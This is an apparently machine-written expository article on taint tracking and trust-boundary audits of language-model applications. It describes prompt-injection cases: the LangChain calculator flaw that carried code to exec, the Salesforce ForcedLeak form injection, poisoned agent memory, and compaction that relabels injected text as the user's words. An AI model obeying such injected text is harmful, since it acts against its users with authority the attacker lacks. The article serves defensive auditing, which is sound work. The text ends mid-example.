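# Source-to-sink trust-boundary analysis for auditing language-model applications before release

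## Taint tracking and trust boundaries

Source-to-sink trust-boundary analysis is a method for reviewing the security of software that relies on a language model. Before release, an auditor examines the code, prompts and configuration to determine whether an outsider's text can pass through the prompt and the model and trigger an action that the outsider has no right to cause. The method takes most of its vocabulary from taint tracking, a technique for following untrusted data through ordinary programs. The rest comes from threat modelling, the practice of drawing a system and marking where an attacker could touch it. Both techniques are older than language models but fit them well, except at the model call.

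### Language-model applications and prompt injection

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. The developer of an application usually writes a prompt template, which is fixed wording with placeholders. At run time the program fills each placeholder with a value, such as a user's question, a customer's email or a web page, then sends the completed prompt to the model (the model call) and receives a reply. A simple chatbot displays the reply on the screen, but in many other applications the reply goes back into the program, often as a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and supplies its arguments. The surrounding code, not the model, runs the function, which may query a database, send a message or start a shell command. An agent is an application that does this in a loop, putting each tool's result into the next prompt until the model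 produces a final answer.

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text as an instruction that the developer meant it to treat as data. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* gives the harmless example of a shoe shop's chatbot whose template tells it to be polite and discuss only shoes. The program appends the customer's message to that template. If the message reads like a new instruction to insult the customer, the bot will very probably obey it. Injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the application, and indirect when the text is in content that the application fetched, such as a web page. The name dates from the summer of 2022. Willison (2025), in *Why AI systems might never be secure*, quotes The Economist's account that he and others coined it independently.

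### Taint tracking on five lines

Taint is a mark on data that an untrusted party may have influenced. Taint tracking carries the mark along as the program uses the data. A small program that looks up the weather is enough to show the rules:

```
1  city  = read_form("city")
2  label = strip(city)
3  safe  = shell_quote(label)
4  cmd   = "weather --place=" + safe
5  run_shell(cmd)
```

Line 1 is the source, the point where an outsider's text enters. Anyone who can reach the web form can choose the value, so the analysis marks `city` as tainted. Line 2 calls `strip`, which trims spaces from the ends of the value. The result consists of characters from `city`, so the analysis marks `label` as tainted too. This step requires either the code of `strip` or a summary, which briefly states which inputs influence which outputs.

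Line 3 applies a sanitizer, a function that makes a value harmless for one particular use. This one wraps the text so that the shell reads it as a single word and never as a command, so the analysis removes the mark. Line 4 joins a constant to a clean value, so the result is clean. Line 5 is the sink, the operation with an outside effect. Its argument carries no mark, so the tool reports nothing.

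Now suppose the programmer had written `label` instead of `safe` in line 4. One tainted operand taints the result, so the joined value is still marked when it reaches the shell, and the tool reports a path from line 1 to line 5.

Taint tracking relies heavily on declarations that people write. Someone has to specify that web forms are sources, that shells are sinks, and that `shell_quote` makes data safe to pass to a shell. Each sanitizer has to be matched to the sinks it protects, since quoting for a shell does nothing to protect a database query. If one of these declarations is wrong, the tool's verdict can be wrong too, even if it follows every assignment correctly.

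### From the lattice model to web scanners

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied the mathematics. Her concern was secrecy: top-secret data must not end up in an unclassified file, even by a roundabout route. In her model every storage object has a security class. A relation A → B holds when information in class A may flow into class B, and an operator ⊕ gives the class of a value that combines several others. If a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, security requires

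class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

Denning showed that, under assumptions that follow from the meaning of "flow", the classes form a lattice, an ordered structure in which any two classes have a least upper bound. Because the flow relation is transitive, a sequence of steps is secure if each step is secure, so a compiler can check a program one statement at a time. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, which followed in 1977, describes such a check, simple enough for the analysis phase of most compilers of the day.

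Taint tracking is the smallest useful case of this model. It tracks trustworthiness instead of secrecy and has two classes, clean and tainted. Clean data may flow anywhere, but tainted data may not flow into an object whose class is fixed as clean, such as the sink in line 5. Tainted ⊕ anything is tainted.

Denning also distinguished explicit flows, in which a statement copies data, from implicit flows. For example, if b is nonzero before `if a = 0 then b := 0` runs, anyone who inspects b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment was skipped. Many later tools ignore implicit flows.

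The scripting language Perl made run-time taint tracking available to working programmers. Its taint mode switches on automatically when a program runs with different real and effective user identities, and so may have permissions that the person who started it lacks. Command-line arguments, environment variables and file input start out tainted, and the program stops with an error if it tries to use them in a shell command or to modify a file. The usual way to remove the taint is to match the value against a pattern and keep the part that matched. Perl does not check the pattern, so one that matches everything removes the taint just as well as a strict one. According to the manual, taint mode is "intended to prevent stupid mistakes, not to remove the need for thought."

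Static tools apply the same rules without running the program. They spread with web applications, after the first public discussion of SQL injection in 1998. In this attack, text from a web form changes the meaning of a database query. The form field is the source and the query is the sink. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the text separately from the command. Static tools give their results before the program can do harm, an advantage Denning had already listed for her compiler check.

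### Trust boundaries

Threat modelling starts from a diagram of the system, with boxes for its parts and arrows for the data that flows between them. A trust boundary is a line drawn across an arrow where data passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust.

GTKlondike, in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, draws three such lines for a typical application: between the model and external sources of prompts, such as users, websites and emails; between the model and the server-side functions it can request; and between the model and private data stores. The first boundary applies in both directions, because anyone who shapes the input can also shape the output, which may then reach other people. GTKlondike concludes that developers should treat all model output as untrusted and enforce permissions at the functions and data stores, since a model has no notion of authorisation.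 Shostack, in *PHANTOM-B*, holds that ordinary data-flow diagrams can already represent language models and MCP servers, which offer tools to models through a common protocol.

On such a diagram, a source is a place where an outsider's text crosses a boundary into the system. A privileged sink acts with authority that the writer of that text does not have. The weather program has a privileged sink if a stranger fills in the form and the shell runs under the company's account. If a user runs the same five lines on her own laptop, the taint analysis gives the same result, but she gains nothing by attacking them.

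### Why "no path found" is weaker than "no path exists"

An analysis over-approximates when it reports every real path along with some that do not exist. Specialists call such an analysis sound, meaning that if it reports no path, none exists. An analysis under-approximates when it misses real paths. Perl's taint mode does both. It may treat a whole expression as tainted because one part is, which is too strict. It also treats the result of a conditional expression as clean when only the condition is tainted, so it misses an implicit flow in Denning's sense.

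Better engineering cannot remove the trade-off altogether. Suppose an analyser always finished, found every real path and reported no false ones. Take any program P that touches neither the form nor the shell, and build a new program that runs P and then passes the form field to the shell. The new program has a path from source to sink exactly when P halts. The analyser could therefore be used to determine, for every program, whether it halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. So any analyser that always gives an answer must, for some programs, either miss a real path or report a false one.

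Denning knew of a related result by Harrison and colleagues on whether access rights can leak in a general system, and she responded by looking for restrictions that would make security easy to decide. The drawback is that her compiler check over-approximates. It inspects every statement, including those in a branch that never runs, so it rejects some harmless programs.

Tools for daily use tend to give up some soundness, partly because developers stop reading a scanner that raises too many false alarms and partly because sound analysis takes more computation. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner for agent code that follows taint within a single function but not from one function into another, so it can miss a path that runs through two functions. When a tool finds no path, that result depends on the tool's analysis, its lists of sources and sinks, and the files it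 read. Showing that no path exists in the program requires a sound analysis, correct lists and access to all the relevant code. An audit therefore needs a verdict of "unresolved", alongside "survives" and "closed", for cases where a tool found no path but those requirements were not met.

### What the model call changes

Suppose the weather program asks a model to write the shell command:

```
reply = model("Write a command that shows the weather in " + city)
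run_shell(reply)
```

To decide whether the mark on `city` passes to `reply`, an analyser needs a summary of `model`, but there is no code from which to derive one. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, write the call as o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ]), where T is the template, the p's are the placeholder values and o is the output. The model may copy a placeholder word for word, paraphrase it, reduce it to a yes or no, or ignore it, and it can treat the same value differently under another template. Without further information, an analyser must assume either that every placeholder influences the output or that none does. According to Xu and colleagues, the widely used scanners CodeQL and Semgrep treat the reply as opaque and never mark it as a source, so tracking stops at the model. Denning had noted a similar limitation in her own check, which could not verify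 flows that the program does not specify. She was thinking of compiler defects such as unchecked array bounds, whereas in a language-model application the unspecified flow is part of the design.

Text passed to a model also cannot be sanitized the way a shell argument can. `shell_quote` can guarantee that any text remains data because a shell has a fixed grammar. A prompt has no equivalent because, according to NVIDIA, it combines control and data with nothing that reliably separates them. Developers try to restore the distinction by labelling the data or training models to prioritize the real instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes such measures as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that does not make it. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's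 view that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Labels and warnings may well make an attack less likely to succeed, but they do not justify removing the taint mark.

The NCSC prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy here is a component with its own authority, and the attacker tries to get it to make a request that the attacker could not make. This view shifts attention from the wording of the prompt to the authority behind the sink. NVIDIA similarly recommends that each call to an outside service run with the lowest privilege held by anyone who contributed text to the prompt. In Denning's terms, this is ⊕ applied to everything in the prompt. The rule is safe but coarse, since a reply limited to "yes" or "no" receives the same mark as one that repeats an attacker's command in full.

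### The calculator flaw, CVE-2023-29374

A simple historical case is LLMMathChain, a calculator in early versions of LangChain, an open-source library for building language-model applications. A user asked a mathematical question in plain English, and the library used a template to prompt the model to turn it into Python code. The library then executed the code and returned the result. The source was the user's question, and the sink was Python's `exec`, which runs whatever code it receives, with only the model between them.

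MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, states that prompt injection could execute arbitrary code in LangChain up to version 0.0.131. The entry has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and lists the attack as needing no privileges and no action by another user. LangChain received the first public report on 30 January 2023 and two more in February. NVIDIA requested the catalogue entry at the end of March because no fix had appeared.

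The design's only apparent safeguard was the template, which asked for mathematics. NVIDIA calls it naive to assume that a template will confine the model to code for solving problems. NVIDIA's security team phrased the input as an order, and the model passed the team's own code to the interpreter. The designers had in effect placed the trust boundary in front of the template and treated the model's reply as their own program's output, although whoever wrote the question could control that reply. Two other LangChain components followed the same pattern, one ending in a request to a web address and the other in a database query.

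NVIDIA ran its tests on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model since superseded, and expected that attacks on other models would need slightly different wording. A newer model might refuse more often, which would lower the attacker's chance of success but leave the path from question to interpreter open. NVIDIA reports that version 0.0.141 fixed the exploit its team had found, but this doesn't establish that no question could reach the interpreter. A scanner that treats model output as clean will miss the flaw, because no tainted data appears to reach `exec`. The scanner of Zhang and colleagues marks the return value of a LangChain call as tainted, and their benchmark includes a reproduction of this flaw.

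### Audit, red-teaming and penetration testing

Red-teaming a model means sending it adversarial prompts, sometimes with a system prompt in place, and recording its failures and how often they occur. Red-teaming text-davinci-003 alone would have shown that it repeats code on request, which is hardly a defect in a model that people use to write code. The danger lay in the `exec` call, which is outside the model.

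A penetration tester needs a running system and permission to attack it. A tester who has run a command on the calculator's server has proved that the path works, including every link that the source code leaves in doubt. An unsuccessful test shows only that the attempts made in the time available did not get through that installation with that version of the model.

A source-to-sink audit examines an application's code, templates and configuration without needing to attack it. Zhang and colleagues note that their scanner runs no injection payloads, and they regard run-time tools as a complement to it. An auditor can find a path that nobody has tried yet, in a product that hasn't been deployed. If a control holds whatever the attacker writes, as when the program accepts only a number and rejects every other reply, the auditor can also conclude that no wording will succeed, which no number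 of failed attacks can show. However, the audit does not estimate how often a model would follow injected text, and it cannot check settings that exist only on the production server. A team's name is a poor guide to whether it audited code or ran attacks. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, for example, examined LangChain's code and then demonstrated the calculator flaw.

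## Untrusted sources

An audit begins by listing every point where an outsider's text can enter the application. These points are untrusted sources because outsiders can write the text, regardless of the channel it arrives through. A customer's email and a customer's remark stored in the company's own database are therefore both untrusted.

### The writer test

For each piece of text that can enter the prompt, the auditor identifies the least trusted party who can change even one character of it. If a sink in the application can do something that this party isn't authorized to do, the text is a source for that sink.

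The one-character threshold is deliberately low. A support ticket may consist almost entirely of dates and codes that the program generated, plus a subject line that the customer typed. An auditor could easily overlook it because it looks like the company's own record. Whether a short subject line leaves room for an attack depends on the rest of the path, which the auditor will examine only if the ticket is on the list of untrusted sources.

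The test depends on a source's least trusted contributor, as NVIDIA's lowest-privilege rule does. In the Black Hat security conference talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler suggests drawing a table with sources across the top and sinks down the side. Each cell names the harm that could follow if an attacker controlled that source. The aim is to find people who can put data into a source that leads to a sink they want to reach.

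Scanners usually sort sources by channel. GitHub's CodeQL divides them into "threat models" that users can switch on or off. Network requests and responses are on by default, while files, command-line arguments, environment variables and database reads are optional. With the default settings, a scan can follow a customer's remark from the web form into the database but does not treat the later read from the database as a new source.

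### The inventory

The entries below cover most applications. A tenant is one of several customers who share an installation.

| Text entering the prompt | Least trusted writer | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | Anyone who can open the chat | Display names and other profile fields |
| Uploaded files | Whoever wrote the file, often not the uploader | File names, author fields, hidden text |
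| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add or edit a document in the collection | Automatic imports |
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | Comments and reviews |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Sender names, quoted replies |
| Tool results | Whoever wrote the data that the tool read | Error messages that repeat the input |
| Tool descriptions | The operator of the tool server | Parameter descriptions |
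| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the application saved | Summaries that the model wrote |
| Other agents' messages | Anyone who can write to those agents' prompts | Files that the agents share |
| Other tenants' data | Every other customer on the installation | Caches and search indexes |

A user message can include text that the user did not write and may never have read. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that people who attach a file or a web address to a coding assistant's chat may unknowingly attach someone else's instructions.

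Tool results cause similar confusion because a trustworthy tool can return text written by outsiders. *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) lists README files, forum posts, developer blogs and openly editable sites such as Wikipedia among the texts that outsiders control and agents read. It also describes a case involving GitHub issues, the public problem reports attached to a software project. The developer's agent fetches these issues with the developer's own credentials, but a stranger can write them.

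When an application connects to an MCP server, it receives each tool's name, description and input schema and passes them to the model. The server's operator can therefore put text in the prompt even if the model never calls the tool. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected this material from 100 servers and found all three fields on all 1,856 tools. They assume that the operator is honest, which suits their study of flaws in honest servers, but an auditor cannot assume this when an application uses a stranger's server. The application also fetches the descriptions when it connects, so the wording in production may differ from what the auditor read.

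Memory can carry untrusted content into later prompts. If an assistant saves a summary of a web page on Monday and reads it back on Friday, Friday's prompt includes content from the page's author. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, warns that corrupt entries can spread through a shared memory because each agent trusts it. Disabling the memory feature may not be enough. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Men and colleagues on agents with harmful goals in their system prompts. Some of the agents still passed those goals to later agents through shared files when the dedicated memory was disabled.

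### Hard cases

**An internal database with a notes field** is a stored source when customers type the notes, the application saves them, and a later prompt includes them. The notes are untrusted even if the database is inside the company network, because customers wrote them. In July 2025, Noma Security reported a flaw of this kind in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. Salesforce also offers Web-to-Lead, a form on a company's public website that saves a visitor's details as a record in the customer database. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* explains that Noma showed an attacker could embed instructions in such a form. The Hacker News' *Salesforce patches critical ForcedLeak* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 and says the danger is that data could be stolen from the customer database.

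Salesforce told the news site Salesforce Ben that its patches prevent agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. That protects one sink, but visitors can still write anything in the form. An auditor examining such an application after the patch should keep listing the record as a source and check it against every other sink.

In a staff wiki with open editing, the least trusted writer is any employee, or any contractor or guest with an account. Whether the wiki is an untrusted source depends on what the assistant reading it can do. If the assistant can only post to a channel where all of these people may already post, a malicious edit gains its writer nothing. If it can approve expenses when a manager uses it, a junior employee's edit might make it approve an expense that the employee could not. The wiki is then an untrusted source for the approval function, even though everyone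 involved works for the company.

**A configuration value that an environment variable can override.** An environment variable is a setting that a program reads from the machine it runs on:

```
rules = env("ASSISTANT_RULES", default="Answer politely.")
```

The developer wrote the variable's default value, but production may use a different one. If only the company's administrators can set the variable, it is usually harmless, since they could change the program anyway. It becomes an untrusted source if a hosting service lets each customer set it through a settings page while the application acts with the hosting company's authority. The line of code shows that the default can be overridden, but not who can override it. Unless the auditor can find out, any path that starts at the variable stays unresolved.

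**Signed content that quotes an outsider.** In April 2025 attackers got Google to send a genuine security alert containing their own text. TechRepublic's *Fake Google Security Alert Hides a Phishing Scam* reports that they registered an application with Google and used the full phishing message as its name, which Google's alert then included. In Moonlock's *Convincing phishing campaign is spoofing a Google email*, Nick Johnson, the developer who reported the scam, says the alert carried a valid DKIM signature, which mail systems use to verify the sending domain. The targets were people, but an agent that trusts signed mail from Google would also have trusted the attackers' text. A signature identifies who sent a message and shows that nobody altered the signed parts on the way, but it does not identify who wrote each sentence, so an auditor has to apply the writer test to the contents of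 the message.

### Two conventions for model output

The model's reply is what reaches the sink, so an auditor also has to decide how to mark it. Under the fresh-source convention, every reply is untrusted, whatever was in the prompt. Under the carry-over convention, a reply is tainted only if something in the prompt was. The following program makes two model calls:

```
1  note = read_database("customer_notes")
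2  cmd1 = model("Write a command to find this file: " + note)
3  run_shell(cmd1)
4  cmd2 = model("Write a command to list today's logs")
5  run_shell(cmd2)
```

A customer wrote the note, and the developer wrote all of the prompt in line 4. The findings are:

| Convention | Shell command in line 3 | Shell command in line 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh source | Reported, starting at the model's reply | Reported, starting at the model's reply |
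| Carry-over, database reads listed as sources | Reported, starting at the customer's note | Not reported |
| Carry-over, database reads not listed | Not reported | Not reported |

For an injection audit, the middle row is right. The model might still write a bad command in line 4, but no outsider can make it do so. The fresh-source convention raises a false alarm in line 4 and does not name the customer in line 3. However, it doesn't depend on a complete list of sources, whereas the carry-over convention silently misses a real path if someone leaves database reads off the list.

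Both conventions are in use. In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues treat replies as fresh sources, starting from a list of 97 model-calling functions, and then discard findings whose prompts an outsider cannot influence. In *Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps via Automated User-Scoped Taint Analysis*, Sen and Liu (2026) carry taint from all of a call's inputs to its output and accept that this may cause false alarms. Brauchler recommends a thought experiment that can follow either convention, with an attacker replacing every model in the design or, for more precision, only the models that receive untrusted data.

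To combine the conventions, an auditor can start from each reply that reaches a sink, trace back to everything in its prompt, and apply the writer test to each piece. If no outsider turns up, either the finding is a false alarm or the inventory is missing an entry.

### Hard-coded prompts

All the text of the prompt in line 4 is fixed in the program (hard-coded), so an outsider cannot insert an instruction into it. He and colleagues discard such calls for this reason.

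The reasoning holds only if the fixed text is everything the model receives. Suppose a nightly job sends the constant prompt "List the urgent support tickets" to an agent with a tool for reading tickets. The first prompt contains no outside text, but the agent then calls the tool, and the second prompt contains the tickets, which customers wrote. A web search that the model provider runs during the call has the same effect, as does a library that automatically adds the conversation history, saved memories or tool descriptions from another company's server. Other people can also change the constant itself in some programs, for example if the program loads it at start-up from a shared document that they can edit.

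The most common way to reintroduce an untrusted source is to add a placeholder. In July 2026 GitHub released a check for this in JavaScript and TypeScript programs, announced in *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026). It reports user-controlled values in a tool description or a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. GitHub's *System prompt injection* uses the example of a chatbot that inserts a persona from the web request into its system prompt. One suggested remedy is to move the persona into a message labelled as the user's, but the persona is still tainted there. The other is to accept only values from a fixed list, such as "pirate", "teacher" and "poet", so that the user can choose only words the developer wrote and cannot add an instruction. The auditor should still list the web request as a source and record the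 fixed list as its control, because a later version might drop the check.

### One user's text in another user's session

In an application with many users, each user is an outsider to the others' sessions. A single taint mark can't capture this, because it marks a value as untrusted without showing whether the user who wrote it is the one whose session is reading it.

Sen and Liu address the problem with Access Flow Guard, a design they presented in June 2026 at SOAP, a workshop on program analysis. It replaces the plain mark with the user's identity. The design recognises functions that receive user input by comparing them with a catalogue drawn from open-source applications, and it tags each input object o with a user u, giving the pair ⟨o, u⟩. A pointer analysis, which works out what objects each variable may refer to, carries the tags through the program. Let T_A(p) be the objects with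 user A's tag that the analysis can reach from a pointer p. The tool reports p when

T_A(p) ≠ ∅ and T_B(p) ≠ ∅ for two different users A and B.

In Denning's terms, a value's class is the set of users who may have influenced it. The operator ⊕ is set union, and a warning appears wherever the set contains two or more users.

One example is a calendar assistant designed for a single user but installed by two people on the same server. It saves answers in Redis, a fast data store, under a key made from the question alone. User A asks for the day's first event, and the program saves the answer. When user B asks the same question, the program returns the saved answer, which is A's appointment. Even a login system that works perfectly may not prevent this, because the cache doesn't distinguish between users.

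Sen and Liu ran a prototype on a simplified version of this program, with a shared in-memory table in place of Redis. It found all three shared objects, reported nothing else, and finished in about 150 milliseconds. The idea works on the case that inspired it, but one small program with a known leak is little evidence of accuracy. They also wrote the list of each user's inputs by hand, although automatic identification is central to the design, and they have yet to run their planned evaluation on 10 to 12 real applications.

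More false alarms seem likely there because the analysis ignores run-time access checks, as Sen and Liu acknowledge. Adding the user's name to the cache key would fix the calendar leak, but the tool would probably still report it because both users' answers would still be in the same table. The published Redis version connects the two users through different ports, and the code alone does not establish that both ports lead to the same data. Replacing Redis with a table avoided this question about deployment.

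Sen and Liu study how user A's secrets can reach user B. A shared store can also carry A's instructions to B, where a sink may act on them with B's authority. For an injection audit, their work therefore adds to the inventory every store that several users' sessions read and write, even if each user is a trusted employee. Some of these stores are outside the application's own code. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, describes a 2023 ChatGPT incident in which a fault in a Redis client library gave some users responses meant for others, though the application code was correct.

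Text can pass from one user to another through an agent without an attacker. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, tested two agents that share state between users, one that queries hospital databases and one that works in a Slack workspace, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one example, a user tells the agent that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent saves this, and a later user who means the calendar year receives a wrong count. Across three datasets, saved conventions like this one changed the outcome in 57 to 71 per cent of runs. Yang and colleagues chose conventions that conflicted with the later tasks, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. But the results show that one user's saved text can readily steer the agent's work for another, and an attacker could use the same route.

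Other users are not an untrusted source if the application strictly separates each user's data. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes SEAgent, a framework that keeps a separate context, memory and set of tool results for each user. An auditor relying on such a design has to confirm the separation for every store, because one shared cache is enough to break it. Many products also share some data between users on purpose. The protocol in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives each user a private session but also has a shared area for data such as when people are free to meet. The agent decides what to write there, so anyone who can influence that decision may be able to add text to every other participant's prompt.

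## Prompt assembly

After listing the sources, the auditor follows their text into the prompt. The program may cut the text, label it, decode it or have another model rewrite it before it gets there. Some of these steps change what the model receives, and others hide who wrote the text.

### Rebuilding the message list

Most applications send the model a list of messages, each with a role. The system role holds the system prompt, the user role holds requests, and the tool role holds tool results. Take a support assistant for an online shop:

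```
1  docs  = search(help_pages, question, top=3)
2  body  = "Help pages:\n" + join(docs) + "\nQuestion: " + question
3  rules = "You answer questions for " + shop_name
4  msgs  = [system(rules)] + history + [user(body)]
5  reply = model(shorten(msgs), tools=[find_order, refund])
```

The auditor starts at the model call in line 5 and works backwards until every piece of the prompt is either a constant or a value from a known source. Then the auditor runs the steps forwards, noting the writer of each piece:

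| Where it appears | Text | Least trusted writer |
|---|---|---|
| System message | "You answer questions for" | Developer |
| System message | Shop name | Whoever can edit the shop's profile |
| Earlier messages | History | Customer, and anyone whose text a tool returned |
| Last user message | Three help pages | Anyone who can edit a help page |
| Last user message | Question | Customer |
| Tool list | Names, descriptions and parameters | Developer |

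The last message has the user role, although the user wrote only part of it.

Xu and colleagues automated this reconstruction for 8,119 pairs of placeholders and replies. Their agent finds direct model calls and calls hidden inside frameworks, infers a plausible value for each placeholder from the surrounding code, and fills in the template. Plausible values suit their study of typical replies, but an auditor should also try implausible ones, such as a very long value or one that copies the template's labels, because an attacker can choose those.

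A logged request from a test run helps check the reconstruction, because frameworks add text that appears nowhere in the application's code. But a short test conversation may never trigger `shorten`, and the log doesn't show the single token sequence that the provider builds from the messages and tool list on its own servers, where the auditor usually can't look.

### What each transform does

String interpolation inserts a value into fixed wording, which preserves every character but removes the boundary between the developer's words and the outsider's. Static tools handle this step well. Zhang and colleagues' scanner looks for the usual Python forms of interpolation that put user input into a system prompt. *Static taint analysis for LLM agents*, by deepclause, describes an analyser for agents written in a language based on Prolog. The analyser applies the usual taint rule for joined strings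 until no new variable becomes tainted, so it can follow a value through any number of joins.

Tainted text stays tainted whatever role it is placed in, as with the persona in GitHub's chatbot example, because the role changes how much authority the model is likely to give the text but not who wrote it. Some interfaces have no roles. For example, an older OpenAI endpoint takes one free-form text, so CodeQL (2026) reclassified its prompt as a user prompt.

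Delimiters, such as tags or quotation marks around untrusted text, show the model where that text begins and ends. The auditor can check in the code whether an outsider can write the closing delimiter and so make the rest of their text appear to be outside the untrusted section. The text remains tainted even if the delimiter cannot be forged.

Search indexes divide documents into chunks and return those that best match a query, which the program then adds to the prompt. A chunk can lose the page's title, its author and any heading that identified the passage as a reader's comment, unless the program copies those details into every chunk. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which examines poisoned agent memories, describes stored text that passes content screening and is then ranked for retrieval by similarity of meaning alone. An attacker who can guess the likely questions can write a passage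 to match them, so text from a source that ranked low in testing could still reach the prompt.

Truncation leaves an outsider in control of whatever remains of their text. It can also remove protections: if `shorten` drops the oldest messages first, it may drop the developer's rules before the outsider's text, and a cut in the middle of a message may remove a closing delimiter. A length limit removes taint only if nothing harmful fits within it, and a destructive shell command can be very short.

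Decoding turns an encoded value, such as base64 text, back into readable characters, so a filter that runs before the decoder checks different characters from the ones the model will receive. *Taint Analysis Stubs*, a guide to a plugin for the PHP analyser Psalm, lists an "unescape" annotation as a way to avoid missed findings. The annotation restores a taint that an earlier step removed. Leaving the text encoded isn't a dependable safeguard, since many models can read common encodings.

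Tool schemas enter the prompt through a separate argument, so an auditor who reads only the message list will miss them. In one of GitHub's examples, a topic from a web request becomes part of a lookup tool's description. For tools on an outside server, Zhang and colleagues provide a command that connects to the live server and checks the tool descriptions for suspicious instructions without calling any tool.

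### Summaries and compaction

A second model's summary of a document may share no phrase with the original and still carry the outsider's instruction. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) observes that text can lose its labels when it is paraphrased or combined. It adds that treating everything derived from untrusted text as untrusted would be safer but could prevent much of an agent's useful work. That drawback applies to systems that block actions at run time. In an audit, marking a summary as tainted only gives the auditor another path to examine.

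In compaction, a model summarizes the earlier turns of a conversation when the history approaches the model's length limit, and the program continues from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 recorded automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the summary went back into the conversation as a user message. Text from web pages and tools could then appear where other components expect the user's own words.

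Fei and colleagues tested the consequences of this with Progent, a defence that derives an agent's permitted actions from the user's request. A user had said which account should receive the rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different account as plain data. When the user later asked to pay the rent, the policy derived from the summary allowed the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases with one policy generator and 59 per cent with another, while the policy derived from the user's own words never allowed it. They used a version of Progent modified to write a new policy for each request instead of one per session, as its standard integrations do. The agent finished 68 per cent of later tasks with this change and only 12 per cent without it.

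An application can also lose track of who wrote a piece of text before the summariser runs. Dabirsiaghi (2026) examined coding agents in *Compaction Laundering* that flatten the message list into one string, with a plain-text label showing who wrote each turn. Five of them did not escape copies of those labels inside files or web pages, so an outsider could write a line that looked like the user's. The summary attributed that line to the user in 87 to 100 per cent of trials. Four agents that kept roles in separate fields, including Codex, never made this mistake.

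The two findings about Codex are compatible. Its summariser has access to who wrote each message, but Codex still returns the summary under the user's role, so an auditor has to check both what goes into compaction and which role the summary is returned under. Dabirsiaghi works for the security company Pixee and ran most of the tests on synthetic conversations. The agents acted on the false instruction almost every time in short conversations, but only about 20 to 40 per cent of the time in full-length ones.

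A better summariser cannot fully solve the problem, as Fei and colleagues prove. Consider any system that decides from text alone whether to allow a sensitive action, such as a payment to the account number in an invoice. Let P_L be the distribution of the text it reads when a legitimate supplier wrote the invoice, and P_A the distribution when an attacker did. If p_L and p_A are the probabilities that the system allows the payment in each case, then

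p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. The proof uses the fact that the system's decision depends only on the text, so its chance of allowing the payment is a function of the text with values between 0 and 1. The averages of such a function under the two distributions can't differ by more than TV. If the attacker imitates genuine invoices perfectly, TV is zero, and the system accepts the forged account number exactly as often as a real one. Injected instructions are easier to catch because genuine invoices don't normally contain text addressed to the model. To do better on forged data, the program has to record each piece of text's author when the text arrives.

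### When a transform removes taint

A transform removes taint if it reduces the text to a set of values that are all harmless at the sink. Let X be every text the attacker could write and f the transform. The auditor works out

f(X) = { f(x) : x ∈ X }

and checks every value in that set against the sink. As with any sanitizer, the answer depends on the sink. Psalm treats numbers as clean for database queries and shell commands, because a number cannot contain either. It keeps the taint on numbers that set how long a program waits, since an attacker could choose a very large one.

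| Transform | What the attacker can still produce | Is the taint gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary by a model | Almost any short text | No |
| Translation by a model | Almost any text in the target language | No |
| One of five category labels, checked by code | Five known words | Yes, if all five are harmless at the sink |
| Date parsed by code | Any date the parser accepts | Yes, if every such date is harmless at the sink |

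A summary keeps the main points of a text, so an injected instruction can survive if an attacker makes it look like the main point. A translation is meant to preserve meaning, so an order in French becomes an order in English.

Suppose a model labels support tickets as billing, delivery, returns, technical or other. The program has to reject any reply that is not one of these words, even if the prompt tells the model to use only them. If the label only chooses a queue, an attacker can only misfile a ticket. But if "returns" triggers an automatic refund, the attacker can try to make the model produce that word, and the label is still tainted when it reaches the refund function. Xu and colleagues place categories and scores near the bottom of their scale of preserved information, just above no trace at all, but that scale does not measure safety, because one bit is enough to approve a payment.

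A date that passes a strict parser cannot contain a sentence, so it is safe to insert into another prompt as text. But if the date is passed to a function that deletes all records older than it, a date far in the future could erase everything. The auditor should also read the parser's error branch, because some programs return the original string when the date is invalid. Filters that check one character at a time also let instructions through, because allowing only letters and spaces still permits most English sentences.

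### How memory loses the origin

As code, the earlier example of a web summary saved on Monday and read back on Friday has three lines for each day:

```
1  page  = fetch(url)
2  fact  = model("Note anything useful for later: " + page)
3  save_memory(fact)

4  facts = load_memory()
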